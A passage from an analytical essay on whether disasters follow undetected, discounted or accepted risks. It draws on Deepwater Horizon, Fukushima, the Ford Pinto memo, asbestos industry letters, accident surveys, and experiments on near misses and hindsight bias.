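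By then *e* was far above *t*, but *b* appears to have been low, so the men on the rig discounted the risk. The best evidence for a low *b* is that they stayed on board. Anderson was among the dead. According to Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit*, one of BP's representatives was still defending an implausible explanation of the readings less than a week later.

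Transocean had received a warning four months earlier, in December 2009, when gas entered the pipework of one of its North Sea rigs after the crew had run a similar test and declared it a success. That crew closed the well in time. Transocean prepared a presentation with the message that "tested barriers can fail", but by its own account never sent it to the Deepwater Horizon. The incident still counts towards Transocean's *e*.

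### Carelessness or a choice

The National Commission published a table of nine decisions that had increased the risk of a blowout. It found that a less risky alternative had been available every time. Seven of the decisions saved time, and it was unclear whether the other two did. BP's staff on shore made six of the nine, including using too few centralizers and not having the cement examined.

BP may have knowingly traded safety for money. In a letter quoted by Oil Change International, a campaign group, a congressional committee wrote that it appeared that BP "repeatedly chose risky procedures in order to reduce costs and save time".

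The National Commission was more cautious. It found no sign that anyone had formally compared the risks of the alternatives, and it could not say whether anyone had "consciously chose[n]" a riskier option because it was cheaper. At a hearing in November 2010, its members had gone further, saying they did not believe individual workers had put profit over safety. Facing South's *Spill panel* (2010) questioned how they could know that, given how many of the decisions had saved money.

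The table would look much the same whether or not the engineers knowingly accepted the risk. Engineers who want to finish a job, and never ask how dangerous the quicker method is, will trade safety for time without deciding to. The table also includes only decisions that increased the risk. It leaves out that BP gave up on reaching its planned depth because the rock was fragile, and that it flew out the extra centralizers before deciding against them. Without a list of the times when BP chose the slower and safer method, nobody can tell how strongly it favoured speed.

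In September 2014, Judge Carl Barbier of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana ruled that the Deepwater Horizon spill had resulted from BP's "gross negligence" and "willful misconduct", and that BP had been "reckless". He assigned 67 percent of the fault to BP, 30 percent to Transocean and 3 percent to Halliburton. The finding of gross negligence raised the maximum fine per barrel of oil to about four times that for an ordinary spill.

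Barbier described gross negligence as an extreme departure from the care the situation required. A company can meet that description with a *b* of nearly zero. But he also found that BP's negligent acts, taken together, showed a conscious disregard of known risks, which is close to a definition of accepted risk.

Barbier had some evidence that the National Commission did not. The Commission, which reported within a year of the blowout, believed that BP's men on the rig had not consulted anyone on shore about the strange readings. Barbier found that Vidrine had discussed them by telephone with Mark Hafle, a BP engineer in Houston, while the crew was replacing the mud. Neither man stopped the work. The call makes BP look worse, but it does not show that either man expected a blowout. Vidrine may have wanted reassurance, or he may have been describing a problem he thought he had solved.

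The two accounts also differ on the cement. The National Commission suspected the unstable foam. Barbier's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014) agrees the cement was unstable but concludes that this did not cause the blowout. On 19 April the crew had tried to close a pair of valves near the bottom of the casing. The valves should have shut at about 600 psi, but the crew raised the pressure to 3,142 psi. Barbier concluded that the casing broke near the bottom and that the cement went through the break into the wrong place. BP's team assumed that the valves had closed. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) found that evidence available before the blowout indicated that the valves had probably not sealed, and that nobody acted on it. There were warnings on either account, so *e* was high.

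BP's *b* is less clear, partly because it depends on who counts as BP. JD Supra reports that BP wanted to be liable only for acts it had authorised or later approved, but that the court held it responsible for its employees' gross negligence. That may be good law, but it lets a court combine one employee's awareness of a danger with another's authority over the work, which the test for accepted risk does not allow. The men on the rig probably did not expect a blowout. The engineers on shore were in no danger themselves, so their inaction is weaker evidence of what they believed. Their emails show more concern about stuck equipment and cracked rock than about a blowout, which again suggests that they discounted the risk.

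The criminal cases add little. BP pleaded guilty in 2012 to eleven counts of manslaughter, but the old maritime statute behind those counts requires only ordinary negligence. Prosecutors also charged Vidrine and Robert Kaluza, BP's other representative on the rig, with manslaughter, but dropped those charges in 2015.

### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. The plant lost its cooling, and three reactors melted down. Most of the site stood about 10 metres above sea level. Three years earlier, the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had received an estimate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres there.

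The estimate was based on a 2002 assessment by a government panel of earthquake specialists. *【論説】東電株主代表訴訟・控訴審の株主敗訴* (2025), a statement by the political party Greens Japan, summarises the assessment. The panel expected an earthquake of about magnitude 8, with a tsunami, somewhere off a long stretch of the Pacific coast, and put the chance at about 20 percent within 30 years. The stretch included the sea off Fukushima, where no such earthquake was on record. In 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated how such an earthquake and tsunami would affect the plant. TEPCO's managers thought the experts disagreed too much for the company to act on the result. They referred the question to an academic society and built no new defences in the meantime.

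The panel's forecast allows a rough estimate of *e*. The panel put the chance of such an earthquake at about 6 percent in 30 years for any particular part of the coast, or 0.2 percent a year. An analyst who gave the panel only an even chance of being right, and assumed that the earthquake would flood the reactors, would get 0.1 percent a year, or 1 in 1,000. A common target for nuclear plants is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of serious damage to a reactor core. On these assumptions, *e* was ten times too high even for someone who doubted the panel.

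Two courts in Tokyo disagreed about whether this was enough. TEPCO's shareholders had sued former executives on the company's behalf, and in July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay 13.32 trillion yen, or $97 billion (Fortune, 2022). The judges considered the 2002 assessment reliable enough to require action. They said TEPCO could have protected the plant in about two years, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), and noted that parts of the plant already had watertight rooms.

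In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the order. It found that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). It also held that the long-term predictions were not "pressing data" that called for immediate measures, as MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025) reported. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

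The courts disagreed mostly about *e*. Both considered the same estimate, and neither had to decide whether an executive privately expected the wave. If the District Court was right about the assessment, TEPCO's managers discounted the risk, and if the High Court was right, the risk was undetected. Managers who believed the estimate but delayed because defences were expensive would have accepted the risk. Their request for more research fits any of these cases, because asking specialists is a sensible first response to a doubtful warning and also a convenient way to postpone spending.

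The evidence a court demands may depend on what it thinks the defendants should have done. In a separate criminal case, prosecutors argued that three executives should have shut the plant down until it had better protection. Shutting down a plant is much more drastic than making rooms watertight, so it needs stronger evidence, meaning a higher *t*. The District Court acquitted the three in 2019, and the High Court upheld the verdict. The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs* described the High Court's decision as at odds with the 2022 civil ruling. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals in March 2025. Maeda (2025), in *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, thought the outcome predictable, because Japanese courts consider how foreseeable a harm was together with what the defendant could have done to avoid it.

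Other courts have ordered TEPCO to compensate people who had to leave their homes. Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026) reports that a court in Osaka awarded them about 90 million yen in September 2026. These awards help little in classifying the risk, because a Japanese nuclear operator has to pay for the damage from an accident whether or not it was at fault. The Osaka court did not hold the government responsible, following a 2022 Supreme Court ruling that the accident might well have happened even if regulators had ordered TEPCO to act. A judge who decides a case on that ground does not need to settle what anyone knew. *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* reports that the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine more lawsuits by evacuees in January 2026, which left TEPCO liable but not the government.

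### The Ford Pinto memo

The Ford Pinto is probably the best-known example of a company supposedly calculating how many deaths it would accept. Ford launched the small car in 1970 with its fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could crush and puncture it. In 1977 *Mother Jones* magazine published an article about people who had burned to death in Pintos. The article drew on a 1973 internal Ford memo that compared the cost of preventing fuel leaks with the value of the lives this would save.

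The calculation was simple. The benefits were 180 deaths avoided at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700:

180 × $200,000 + 180 × $67,000 + 2,100 × $700 ≈ $49.5 million

The costs were $11 for each of 12.5 million cars and light trucks:

12,500,000 × $11 = $137.5 million

The cost was nearly three times the benefit, so these figures did not justify the change. Many people concluded that Ford had decided to let 180 Pinto drivers and passengers burn because compensating their families would be cheaper.

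The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that Ford had prepared the memo for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which was considering a new rule on fuel leaks. The 12.5 million vehicles were those that all manufacturers sold in the United States in a year, not just Pintos or Fords. The memo dealt with leaks when a vehicle rolls over, not when another car hits it from behind. The $200,000 came from the regulator's estimate of what a death costs society, not a forecast of what Ford would pay in a lawsuit. The memo dates from about three years after the Pinto went on sale, so it cannot have influenced the decision to launch the car.

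*Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (1992) describes Dennis Gioia's time at Ford, where he became recall coordinator in 1973. To spot defects that might require a recall, he looked for parts that failed often and for an identifiable reason. The reports of Pinto fires were few and scattered, and at first they did not match that pattern. He later saw a burned-out Pinto, which disturbed him, and learned of crash tests in which the fuel tank had ruptured. His group discussed the car and voted against a recall, with Gioia in the majority. His account is of someone who had discounted the risk, since he owned a Pinto himself and sold it to his sister, which he probably would not have done if he had expected it to catch fire. He later thought that he should have pressed for a recall.

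The memo's history does not clear the managers who approved the car. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages for a boy severely burned in a Pinto fire. The evidence included Ford's own tests, in which prototypes leaked fuel in collisions at about 20 miles per hour. Some improvements would have cost $4 to $8 a car, and a larger set of changes $15.30. The judges concluded that Ford's management knew about the danger and put off fixing it to save money.

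If that is right, at least some managers may have accepted the risk. This is less certain because, as Schwartz pointed out, the Pinto's overall death rate was similar to that of other small cars, although it did worse in fires after rear-end collisions. Every car company sells vehicles in which some people will die, and could make them a little safer for a little more money. Whether Ford's managers accepted a serious risk or an ordinary one depends on how dangerous they thought the Pinto was compared with its competitors, and a rollover calculation for regulators is not evidence of that.

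### The asbestos letters

The asbestos industry left much better evidence of accepted risk. Breathing in asbestos fibres can cause asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that leaves people short of breath and can kill them. Merewether and Price investigated asbestos factories for the British government and reported in 1930 that about a quarter of the workers they examined had scarred lungs. In 1933 Johns-Manville, the largest American manufacturer, settled lawsuits by eleven of its workers on condition that their lawyer not help bring any more.

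Two years later, the editor of a trade magazine called *Asbestos* asked for permission to write about asbestosis, which the magazine had avoided at the companies' request. Sumner Simpson, the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, forwarded the request to Vandiver Brown, a senior lawyer at Johns-Manville, commenting that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Brown agreed that the disease should receive "the minimum of publicity". Paul Brodeur's *Outrageous Misconduct* (1985), a history of the litigation, describes their letters.

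Wanting to keep a danger quiet is weak evidence of *b* by itself. Merck used a sales document to deflect questions about Vioxx, but it had an argument that the drug was harmless. Simpson and Brown did not dispute that asbestos caused asbestosis, and Brown's company had already paid workers who had it. Both men worried about who would hear of the disease. They were also senior enough to press for better protection or a warning. On this evidence, *b* was above *t*, and the companies accepted the risk on the workers' behalf by continuing to expose them without telling them.

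At Macondo, the men who misread the test were in danger, so they had good reason to stop if they believed the well was leaking. Simpson and Brown worked in offices, and secrecy protected their companies from the workers who breathed the asbestos dust, because workers who don't know about a hazard can't demand masks, look for another job or sue. In 1949 Kenneth Smith, a Johns-Manville doctor, examined miners in Quebec and found early signs of asbestosis on some of their X-rays. He advised that a man who was not yet disabled "should not be told of his condition", so that he could keep working.

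Even here, the classification applies only to one disease and one group of workers. Asbestos also causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. These hazards were largely undetected in 1935, because strong evidence came only in the 1950s for lung cancer and around 1960 for mesothelioma. The early studies of asbestosis also covered people who mined or processed the raw fibre, not the many more who later installed insulation. Manufacturers could cite a 1946 survey of American naval shipyards that described covering pipes with asbestos as relatively safe work. The survey was weak evidence of safety, because nearly all the men had done the job for less than ten years and asbestosis usually takes longer to develop. A manager who relied on it had discounted the risk to insulation workers, but might have accepted the risk to the company's own factory workers.

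In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), the first major victory for an insulation worker, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must know what an expert in its field would know and must warn users accordingly. The lawyers for Clarence Borel's family therefore did not have to prove what any executive had believed, and they won without the letters. Simpson's papers came to light a few years later, during other workers' lawsuits, and lawyers used them to seek punitive damages.

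## Counts across many accidents

Challenger, Vioxx and Macondo are famous partly because somebody had written a warning beforehand, so they are a poor guide to how often written warnings precede disasters. To find the share of disasters in each class, researchers would need a large sample with estimates of both *e* and *b* for every release decision. None of the surveys in the table below has such data. They mostly record whether specialists knew about a hazard, or what sort of mistake an engineer had made, and not what the deciders believed when they went ahead.

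The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) has the most detail. It covers 167 serious accidents in which a chemical reaction got out of control. Matousek and Schneider, of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology, analysed 800 structural failures in *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken* (1976). In *A Review of Structural Failures in Ireland* (2016), Duckenfield described 32 cases that he and other senior engineers had come across. Chernov, Sornette and colleagues compared 20 disasters in *Causes of Failures in Intra-Organizational Risk Transmission* (2022) to find out why people inside an organisation fail to pass on what they know about a risk.

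| Sample | How the authors chose it | Whose knowledge they coded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 American chemical accidents, 1980–2001 | Search of over 40 sources for accidents with serious consequences | Anyone who had published on the hazard | Over 90% involved a documented hazard |
| 37 of those accidents | Some information on causes existed | Mainly the company's | Over 60% involved poor identification or evaluation of hazards; 1 hazard was previously unknown |
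| 800 structural failures | Cases from insurance companies | The engineers at fault and their profession | 7% "objectively unknown" where engineers were at fault |
| 32 Irish structural failures and near misses | Technical detail and interesting lessons | Structural engineers in general | No new type of failure |
| 20 disasters | Cases for a study of failed communication about risk | People inside the organisations | One cause of failed communication in 18 |

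Barry Turner's 84 official accident reports cannot fill the gap, because his definition of a disaster tended to leave out accepted risks.

### Hazards in the handbook

Over 90 percent of the 167 chemical accidents involved a hazard already described in literature available to the industry. Undetected risk may still account for more than the remaining accidents, because a company may not know about a published hazard if its staff have not looked it up. A U.S. Chemical Safety Board survey found that chemical companies generally did not use the reference books and computer programs where they could have found such hazards.

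In June 1999, a truck driver brought sodium hydrosulfide to Whitehall Leather in Michigan during the night shift. The supervisor had only ever received ferrous sulfate, which the staff called pickle acid, on that shift. He assumed that this was more of it and sent the driver to the pickle acid tank. The two chemicals produced hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas, which killed the driver. A chemist could have predicted the reaction, but the supervisor did not know what was in the truck.

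A documented hazard also doesn't automatically put *e* above *t*. Managers can learn from a textbook that two chemicals make a poisonous gas, but the probability of a death also depends on how likely somebody at a particular plant is to mix them. To estimate that, Whitehall's managers would have had to consider deliveries, nicknames for chemicals and who was on duty at night.

Managers who consulted a public source could still be reassured. The National Fire Protection Association rated chemicals for instability on a scale from 0 to 4, and the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used those ratings to choose which reactive chemicals to regulate. But the association had designed the ratings for emergency crews, and they did not cover what happens when substances mix, except for reactions with water. About 60 percent of the accidents involved chemicals that the association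 had not rated or had rated 0, and only about 10 percent involved chemicals rated 3 or 4.

The explosion that killed five employees of Napp Technologies in New Jersey in 1995 is an example. Napp was blending aluminium powder, rated 1, with sodium hydrosulfite, rated 2, and water probably got into the blender. The association had no rating for the mixture, but it was rated 3 on a safety data sheet from Napp's customer. An analyst who checked only the association's ratings would have got a lower *e* than one who also read the data sheet.

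OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency jointly investigated the explosion and recommended that both agencies consider regulating more reactive chemicals. By October 2002, neither had changed its rules to cover these hazards better. This delay was also a decision made after a warning, and could be discounting or acceptance, depending on whether officials doubted the danger or thought new rules would cost too much.

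The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found information about causes for only 37 of the 167 accidents. An accident could have several causes. In 9 of the 37, the company had not done enough to identify the hazard, and in 16 it had not evaluated the hazard properly. Poor procedures for storing or handling chemicals contributed to 17. Only one accident involved a previously unknown reactive hazard.

In March 2001, an undetected hazard killed three people at BP Amoco's plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia. Workers gave up an attempt to start the process and discarded molten plastic into a waste tank. The plastic hardened along the walls and blocked the vents, while the core stayed hot and gave off gas. The tank burst open as workers were trying to remove a cover. The company did not know the plastic could react this way because it had not looked for such hazards thoroughly enough when it developed the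 process.

Concept Sciences in Pennsylvania, by contrast, knew that hydroxylamine was a reactive hazard but evaluated the danger poorly. In February 1999 it was making its first full-scale batch, intended as a 50 percent solution. The concentration in one tank reached 86 percent, and the chemical exploded, killing four employees and a worker at a neighbouring business. The company had not applied its knowledge of the hazard to the process design or the operators' instructions.

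The share of the 37 accidents that counts as undetected depends on what a company "could have known". If a standard handbook counts as available evidence, only the one accident caused by a previously unknown hazard clearly qualifies (3 percent). If the evidence includes only what somebody at the company had noticed, the nine failures of identification may also qualify, raising the share to as much as 27 percent. Most of the 16 failures of evaluation look like discounted risks on either reading, provided a better evaluation would have revealed a serious danger.

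The board used "cause" to mean a weakness in safety management, so its figures have no category for accepted risk, where managers understood a hazard and decided to tolerate it. A company can have poor handling procedures because nobody thought about the danger or because better ones would slow production, and the count of 17 could include both.

The board warned that its data were only a sample and could not support conclusions about rates or trends. OSHA's database contained about 70 percent of the 167 accidents, none of them labelled as reactive. The Environmental Protection Agency had received reports of only a quarter of those that happened between June 1994 and June 1999. The accidents with a known cause are probably not typical either, because someone chose to investigate them. Even if the 37 were a random sample, one unknown hazard among them would be compatible, at the 95 percent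 confidence level, with a true share as high as 14 percent.

### What structural engineers did not know

The blogger cheme_wordsmithy (2012) gives the Swiss survey's percentages in English in *On Ethics and Engineering Disasters*, crediting a page on engineering disasters from Stony Brook University. The percentages cover failures in which engineers were at fault. Insufficient knowledge was the largest category, at 36 percent. Another 16 percent came from underestimating an influence on the structure, 14 percent from ignorance, carelessness or negligence, and 13 percent from forgetfulness and error. In 9 percent, engineers had relied on other people without checking their work enough. Only 7 percent involved a situation that was "objectively unknown".

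These figures are second-hand and translated, so it is hard to be sure what each category meant. "Insufficient knowledge" seems to mean that an engineer did not know something, and "objectively unknown" that the profession did not know it. If *e* includes what the profession knew, about 7 percent of these failures were undetected risks. If a risk counts as undetected whenever the engineer lacked the knowledge, the share could be 43 percent. The chemical accidents had a similar spread, from 3 to 27 percent, for the same reason.

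The 16 percent in which engineers underestimated an influence is the closest match to discounted risk, but some of the other categories could also include discounted risks. *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases*, by Terwel, Boot and Nelisse, describes a collapse in the Dutch city of Maastricht that would fit several of them. For financial reasons, the builders of an apartment block made the lowest balcony thinner than planned, so a concrete ridge under a heavily loaded column no longer rested properly on the foundation wall. When cracks appeared during construction, the builders fitted a steel support, which seemed to solve the problem. In 2003, a few months after they finished the building, the ridge broke and five balconies fell, killing two people. A court fined the engineer responsible for the design 22,500 euros, partly because nobody had investigated further after discovering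 the cracks.

The cracks had raised *e*, but the people who fitted the support apparently believed they had dealt with the danger, so they discounted the risk. A researcher using the Swiss categories might record insufficient knowledge, an underestimated load, carelessness, or too much trust in others. Any of these could be correct, but none would show that there had been a warning.

The Swiss breakdown also leaves out failures for which no engineer was to blame. Some of those may have come from hazards that nobody could have known about, so the share for all 800 cases may not be 7 percent. According to Terwel and colleagues, the cases came from insurance companies, and Matousek and Schneider concluded that effective control could have prevented many of them.

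Duckenfield found no new type of failure among his 32 Irish cases, and could explain every one with contemporary structural theory. He had more than 40 years of experience in structural design, had sometimes been an expert witness, and interviewed other senior engineers, who were often reluctant to discuss their mistakes. But he chose cases with plenty of technical detail and an interesting lesson, so he may have left out collapses that nobody could explain. Even if the 32 cases had been a random sample, finding no new type of failure among them would be compatible with new types making up as much as about 11 percent of failures.

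*Uses of Risk Analysis to Achieve Balanced Safety in Building Design* (National Academies, 1991) reports a committee's judgement that human error might account for as many as 90 percent of structural failures and that natural catastrophes cause few. The figure is not based on a count. It also does not mean that people had a warning in 90 percent of cases, because human error includes both an engineer who has never heard of a hazard and one who dismisses a colleague's memo about it.

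Chemical and structural engineers have had a long time to record hazards in their handbooks, which is probably one reason so few of these accidents involved a hazard unknown to specialists. Specialists may know less about the hazards of a young technology. Duckenfield describes an 1894 survey by the Swiss bridge engineer Edouard Elskes, which covered 42 iron bridges that had collapsed since 1852. Eleven had been too weak for their load, and Elskes could recognise no other cause. Another nine had fallen during load tests, while engineers were checking for weaknesses.

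If some of those 11 bridges failed in ways engineers did not yet understand, undetected risks were much more common among early iron bridges than among modern buildings. But Elskes did not formally explain how he had learned about the collapses or investigated them, so he may have had too little information about these 11. Thalidomide is a clearer case of a hazard that was missing from the literature because the product was new. A survey of new drugs would probably find a larger share of undetected risks than a survey of chemical plants or buildings.

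### Disasters with lost warnings

Chernov and colleagues found one cause of failed communication in 18 of their 20 disasters, or 90 percent. This figure concerns how people inside organisations handled information about risk, so it measures something different from the 90 percent figure for chemical accidents, which concerns what specialists had published.

A study of why warnings get lost also needs disasters that had warnings. The launch of thalidomide would be a poor choice, since nobody at Grünenthal had evidence about birth defects to pass on. The 18 disasters include Challenger, Barings, Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima, whose records already contain many warnings, so they add little independent evidence about how common warnings are. Others, such as the Great Chinese Famine and the SARS outbreak, are not technology disasters of the same kind.

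In *Causes of Failures in Intra- and Inter-organizational Risk Information Transmission*, Chernov (2015) had earlier studied 45 disasters and identified more than 30 recurring causes of failed communication. He also briefly reviewed hundreds of disasters and made a more modest claim about frequency, that people had distorted information about risk before or during "some" of them, sometimes deliberately.

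Disasters are harder to count by class when someone deliberately distorts information, because one person may know about a danger that another does not. Suppose a mine supervisor hides high gas readings from the director, who keeps the mine open. Only the supervisor believes that the risk is serious. If only the director can close the mine, the risk is discounted, since the readings still belong to the organisation's *e*. If the supervisor could have stopped work on that shift, the supervisor accepted the risk. A researcher who records only that "the company knew" cannot tell which of these happened.

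### Two worlds with the same disasters

Even a perfect survey of disasters could not establish how often organisations act on warnings. If every unfixed hazard has a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster, a world where people detect nearly every hazard and act on 95 percent of those they detect could have as many disasters as a world with far fewer hazards where nobody acts on any of them.

| | Careful world | Careless world |
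|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 1,000 | 69 |
| Detected | 980 | 49 |
| Detected and heeded | 931 | 0 |
| Detected but not heeded | 49 | 49 |
| Never detected | 20 | 20 |
| Disasters to expect | About 7 | About 7 |

In both worlds, 69 hazards that could cause a disaster remain, and 49 of these, or 71 percent, came with a warning. Investigators in either world would therefore expect to find an ignored warning before about five of every seven disasters. Managers in the careless world do usually ignore warnings, but investigators in the careful world might conclude the same about their own managers and be badly wrong.

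The same point holds for any numbers. Let *d* be the share of hazards that somebody detects, *h* the heed rate and *s* the share of disasters that had a warning. If warned and unwarned hazards are equally likely to cause a disaster once nobody has fixed them, then

*s* / (1 − *s*) = (1 − *h*) × *d* / (1 − *d*)

In both worlds the left side is 49/20, or 2.45. It is 0.05 × 0.98/0.02 in the careful world and 1 × 0.71/0.29 in the careless world. A researcher who knows only *s* has one equation with two unknowns and cannot solve it for *h*.

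The equation does set a minimum for *d*, which must be at least *s* because *h* cannot be negative. If 71 percent of disasters had a warning, people must have detected at least 71 percent of all hazards. A high share of disasters with warnings is good evidence that detection works fairly well, but managers could be heeding nearly every warning or none.

The assumption that all the hazards are equally dangerous may also be wrong, and this could change the share of disasters with a warning even if people treated warnings the same way. The warnings that managers ignore might mostly be about milder hazards. If the ignored hazards in the careful world were half as likely to cause a disaster as the undetected ones, the share would fall from 71 to 55 percent. But a hazard that gives repeated signs, as the shuttle's foam did, may be more dangerous than average. If the ignored hazards were twice as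 likely to cause a disaster as the undetected ones, the share would rise to 83 percent.

Surveys of disasters also leave out false alarms. Suppose a company's engineers write 200 worried memos, and 2 of them concern faults that later kill someone. An investigator would find a warning before both disasters, but only 1 percent of the memos were followed by one. Unless those two had stronger evidence behind them, such as test results or a very experienced author, *e* was about 0.01 when the managers read them. That may still be above *t* if enough lives were at stake. But a researcher who treats every earlier warning as proof of a serious risk will classify some undetected risks as discounted.

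Terwel and colleagues' comparison of three Dutch collections of structural failures shows the effect of selection. One collection came from a confidential scheme through which anyone in the building industry could report a mistake. Of its 189 cases, 84 percent had caused no damage, because somebody had caught the mistake in time. The other two collections contained 401 incidents from a construction newspaper and 151 disputes that had gone to arbitration. In more than 90 percent of these, the structure was damaged.

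Selection also changed where the mistakes seemed to come from. The main cause lay in the design phase for 61 percent of the confidential reports, 26 percent of the arbitration cases and 15 percent of the newspaper's incidents. This is partly because local building control inspectors sent in nearly 70 percent of the confidential reports, and they often find mistakes before construction is finished. Journalists and arbitrators have little reason to look at a faulty drawing that somebody corrected.

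The 84 percent is not a heed rate either, because an inspector can easily report a mistake that the builder has agreed to fix, while a builder who has decided to ignore one is unlikely to tell anybody. To measure the heed rate, researchers would need to follow every hazard on a list drawn up before the outcomes were known.

The nearest thing to such a list is an estimate, which Terwel and colleagues cite, that the Dutch building industry makes about 20,000 mistakes a year. The newspaper collection contains about 24 incidents a year, or roughly one for every 800 mistakes. That looks more like the careful world than the careless one. But builders may not be catching nearly all their mistakes. Some mistakes do no harm even when nobody notices them. Dutch houses, for example, often have thicker floors and walls than they need to stay up, to keep out noise and cold. The newspaper may also not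 report smaller failures.

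## Experiments on near misses, hindsight and recorded risk

Accident counts do not explain why managers dismiss warnings, and they depend on someone deciding after a disaster how dangerous a product should have looked beforehand. Psychologists can study both problems by giving groups of people the same evidence and changing one detail, such as whether there had been an earlier close call or what the outcome was.

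### Why a near miss can be reassuring

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people, including NASA staff, to judge a manager whose decision had ended in a success, a near miss or a failure. They argue that people count near misses as successes and so feel safer, although only luck prevented a failure. In a second experiment, they showed everyone data on failures but gave only one group a paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often, apparently reasoning that the danger could not be very great if nothing had gone badly wrong yet.

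Surviving a hazard is some evidence that it is mild, but a near miss is more than a survival. Suppose an engineer thinks a part is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 10 percent chance of disaster on each use, or safe, with a 0.1 percent chance. Damage without a disaster happens on 30 percent of uses if the part is dangerous and on 3 percent if it is safe. After one use, the engineer's probability that the part is dangerous should change from 50 percent to one of these figures:

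| What the engineer learns | Chance of this if dangerous | Chance of this if safe | New probability that the part is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 90% | 99.9% | 47% |
| No disaster and no damage | 60% | 96.9% | 38% |
| Damage but no disaster | 30% | 3% | 91% |

A near miss belongs in the last row, but people who count it as a success put it in one of the others. They become a little more confident after an event that should have alarmed them.

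Their inference would be sound if damage were as common with safe parts as with dangerous ones, and if they had seen enough uses. Twenty uses without a disaster would then reduce the probability that the part is dangerous from 50 percent to about 11 percent. The inference would also be sound if the near miss showed that a safeguard had worked as designed and would work again. The shuttle's eroded O-rings were not evidence of that, because they weren't designed to erode.

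When a hurricane turns out to sea, a house's survival is not evidence that it could have withstood the storm. Yet Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, argue that information about such near misses can lower people's estimate of the risk. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, both professional risk experts and members of the public took less protective action after a near miss.

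The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios that included an oil rig in the path of a storm. They limited the term "near miss" to good outcomes that depended on chance, which excludes a heroic last-minute rescue. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks. But after a falling tree just misses their house, someone might instead see it as a disaster that almost happened and cut down the other trees. People differ in which view they tend to take. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale that was developed with 298 people and used to predict how individuals would respond to a near-miss scenario.

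Evidence from real decisions is mixed. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a 1998 study of evacuations in South Carolina, where Hurricane Bertha missed the state in 1996 and Hurricane Fran approached later that year. The researchers found no sign that the first storm had made people take the second less seriously. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports an analysis of problems during NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010, which found that NASA was better at recognising near misses when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the projects. Because the analysis was observational, something else, such as a recent failure, could have made both leaders and engineers more careful.

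The NASA staff in the experiments had relevant expertise, but nobody would die if they chose badly, whereas Morton Thiokol's managers had astronauts' lives and a contract to consider. Fear of killing someone might weaken the near-miss effect, while pressure to launch might strengthen it, and a short written scenario cannot show which would matter more. The experiments show that people can become complacent even without a launch date to meet or a customer to please.

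This mostly supports discounting, because complacent people have a low *b*. But Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they would calculate. After several lucky escapes, a manager might copy a 5 percent failure rate onto a form and still feel that a disaster is very unlikely. The manager accepted the risk if *b* is the number on the form, but discounted it if *b* is the feeling, which probably had more influence on the decision.

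### Judging a decision after the disaster

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes a classic experiment on hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how foreseeable an event was once one knows its outcome. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Four other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence that presented one outcome as true. Each of these four groups read a different outcome, so three of the four outcomes were false.

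Students who did not know the outcome gave the British a 34 percent chance of victory on average, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57 percent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across six versions of the experiment. In every one, people who were told an outcome rated it more likely than people who were not, by between 3.6 and 23.4 percentage points. On average, being told the outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it.

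Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who read that the British had won rated this fact 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, compared with 4.3 among those who did not know the outcome. Accident investigators may likewise see an old memo about the failed part as decisive, though it may not have stood out to a manager who received fifty others that month.

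In later experiments, Fischhoff found that people were largely unaware of this effect. They overestimated what they would have known without being told the outcome, and what other people had known without being told.

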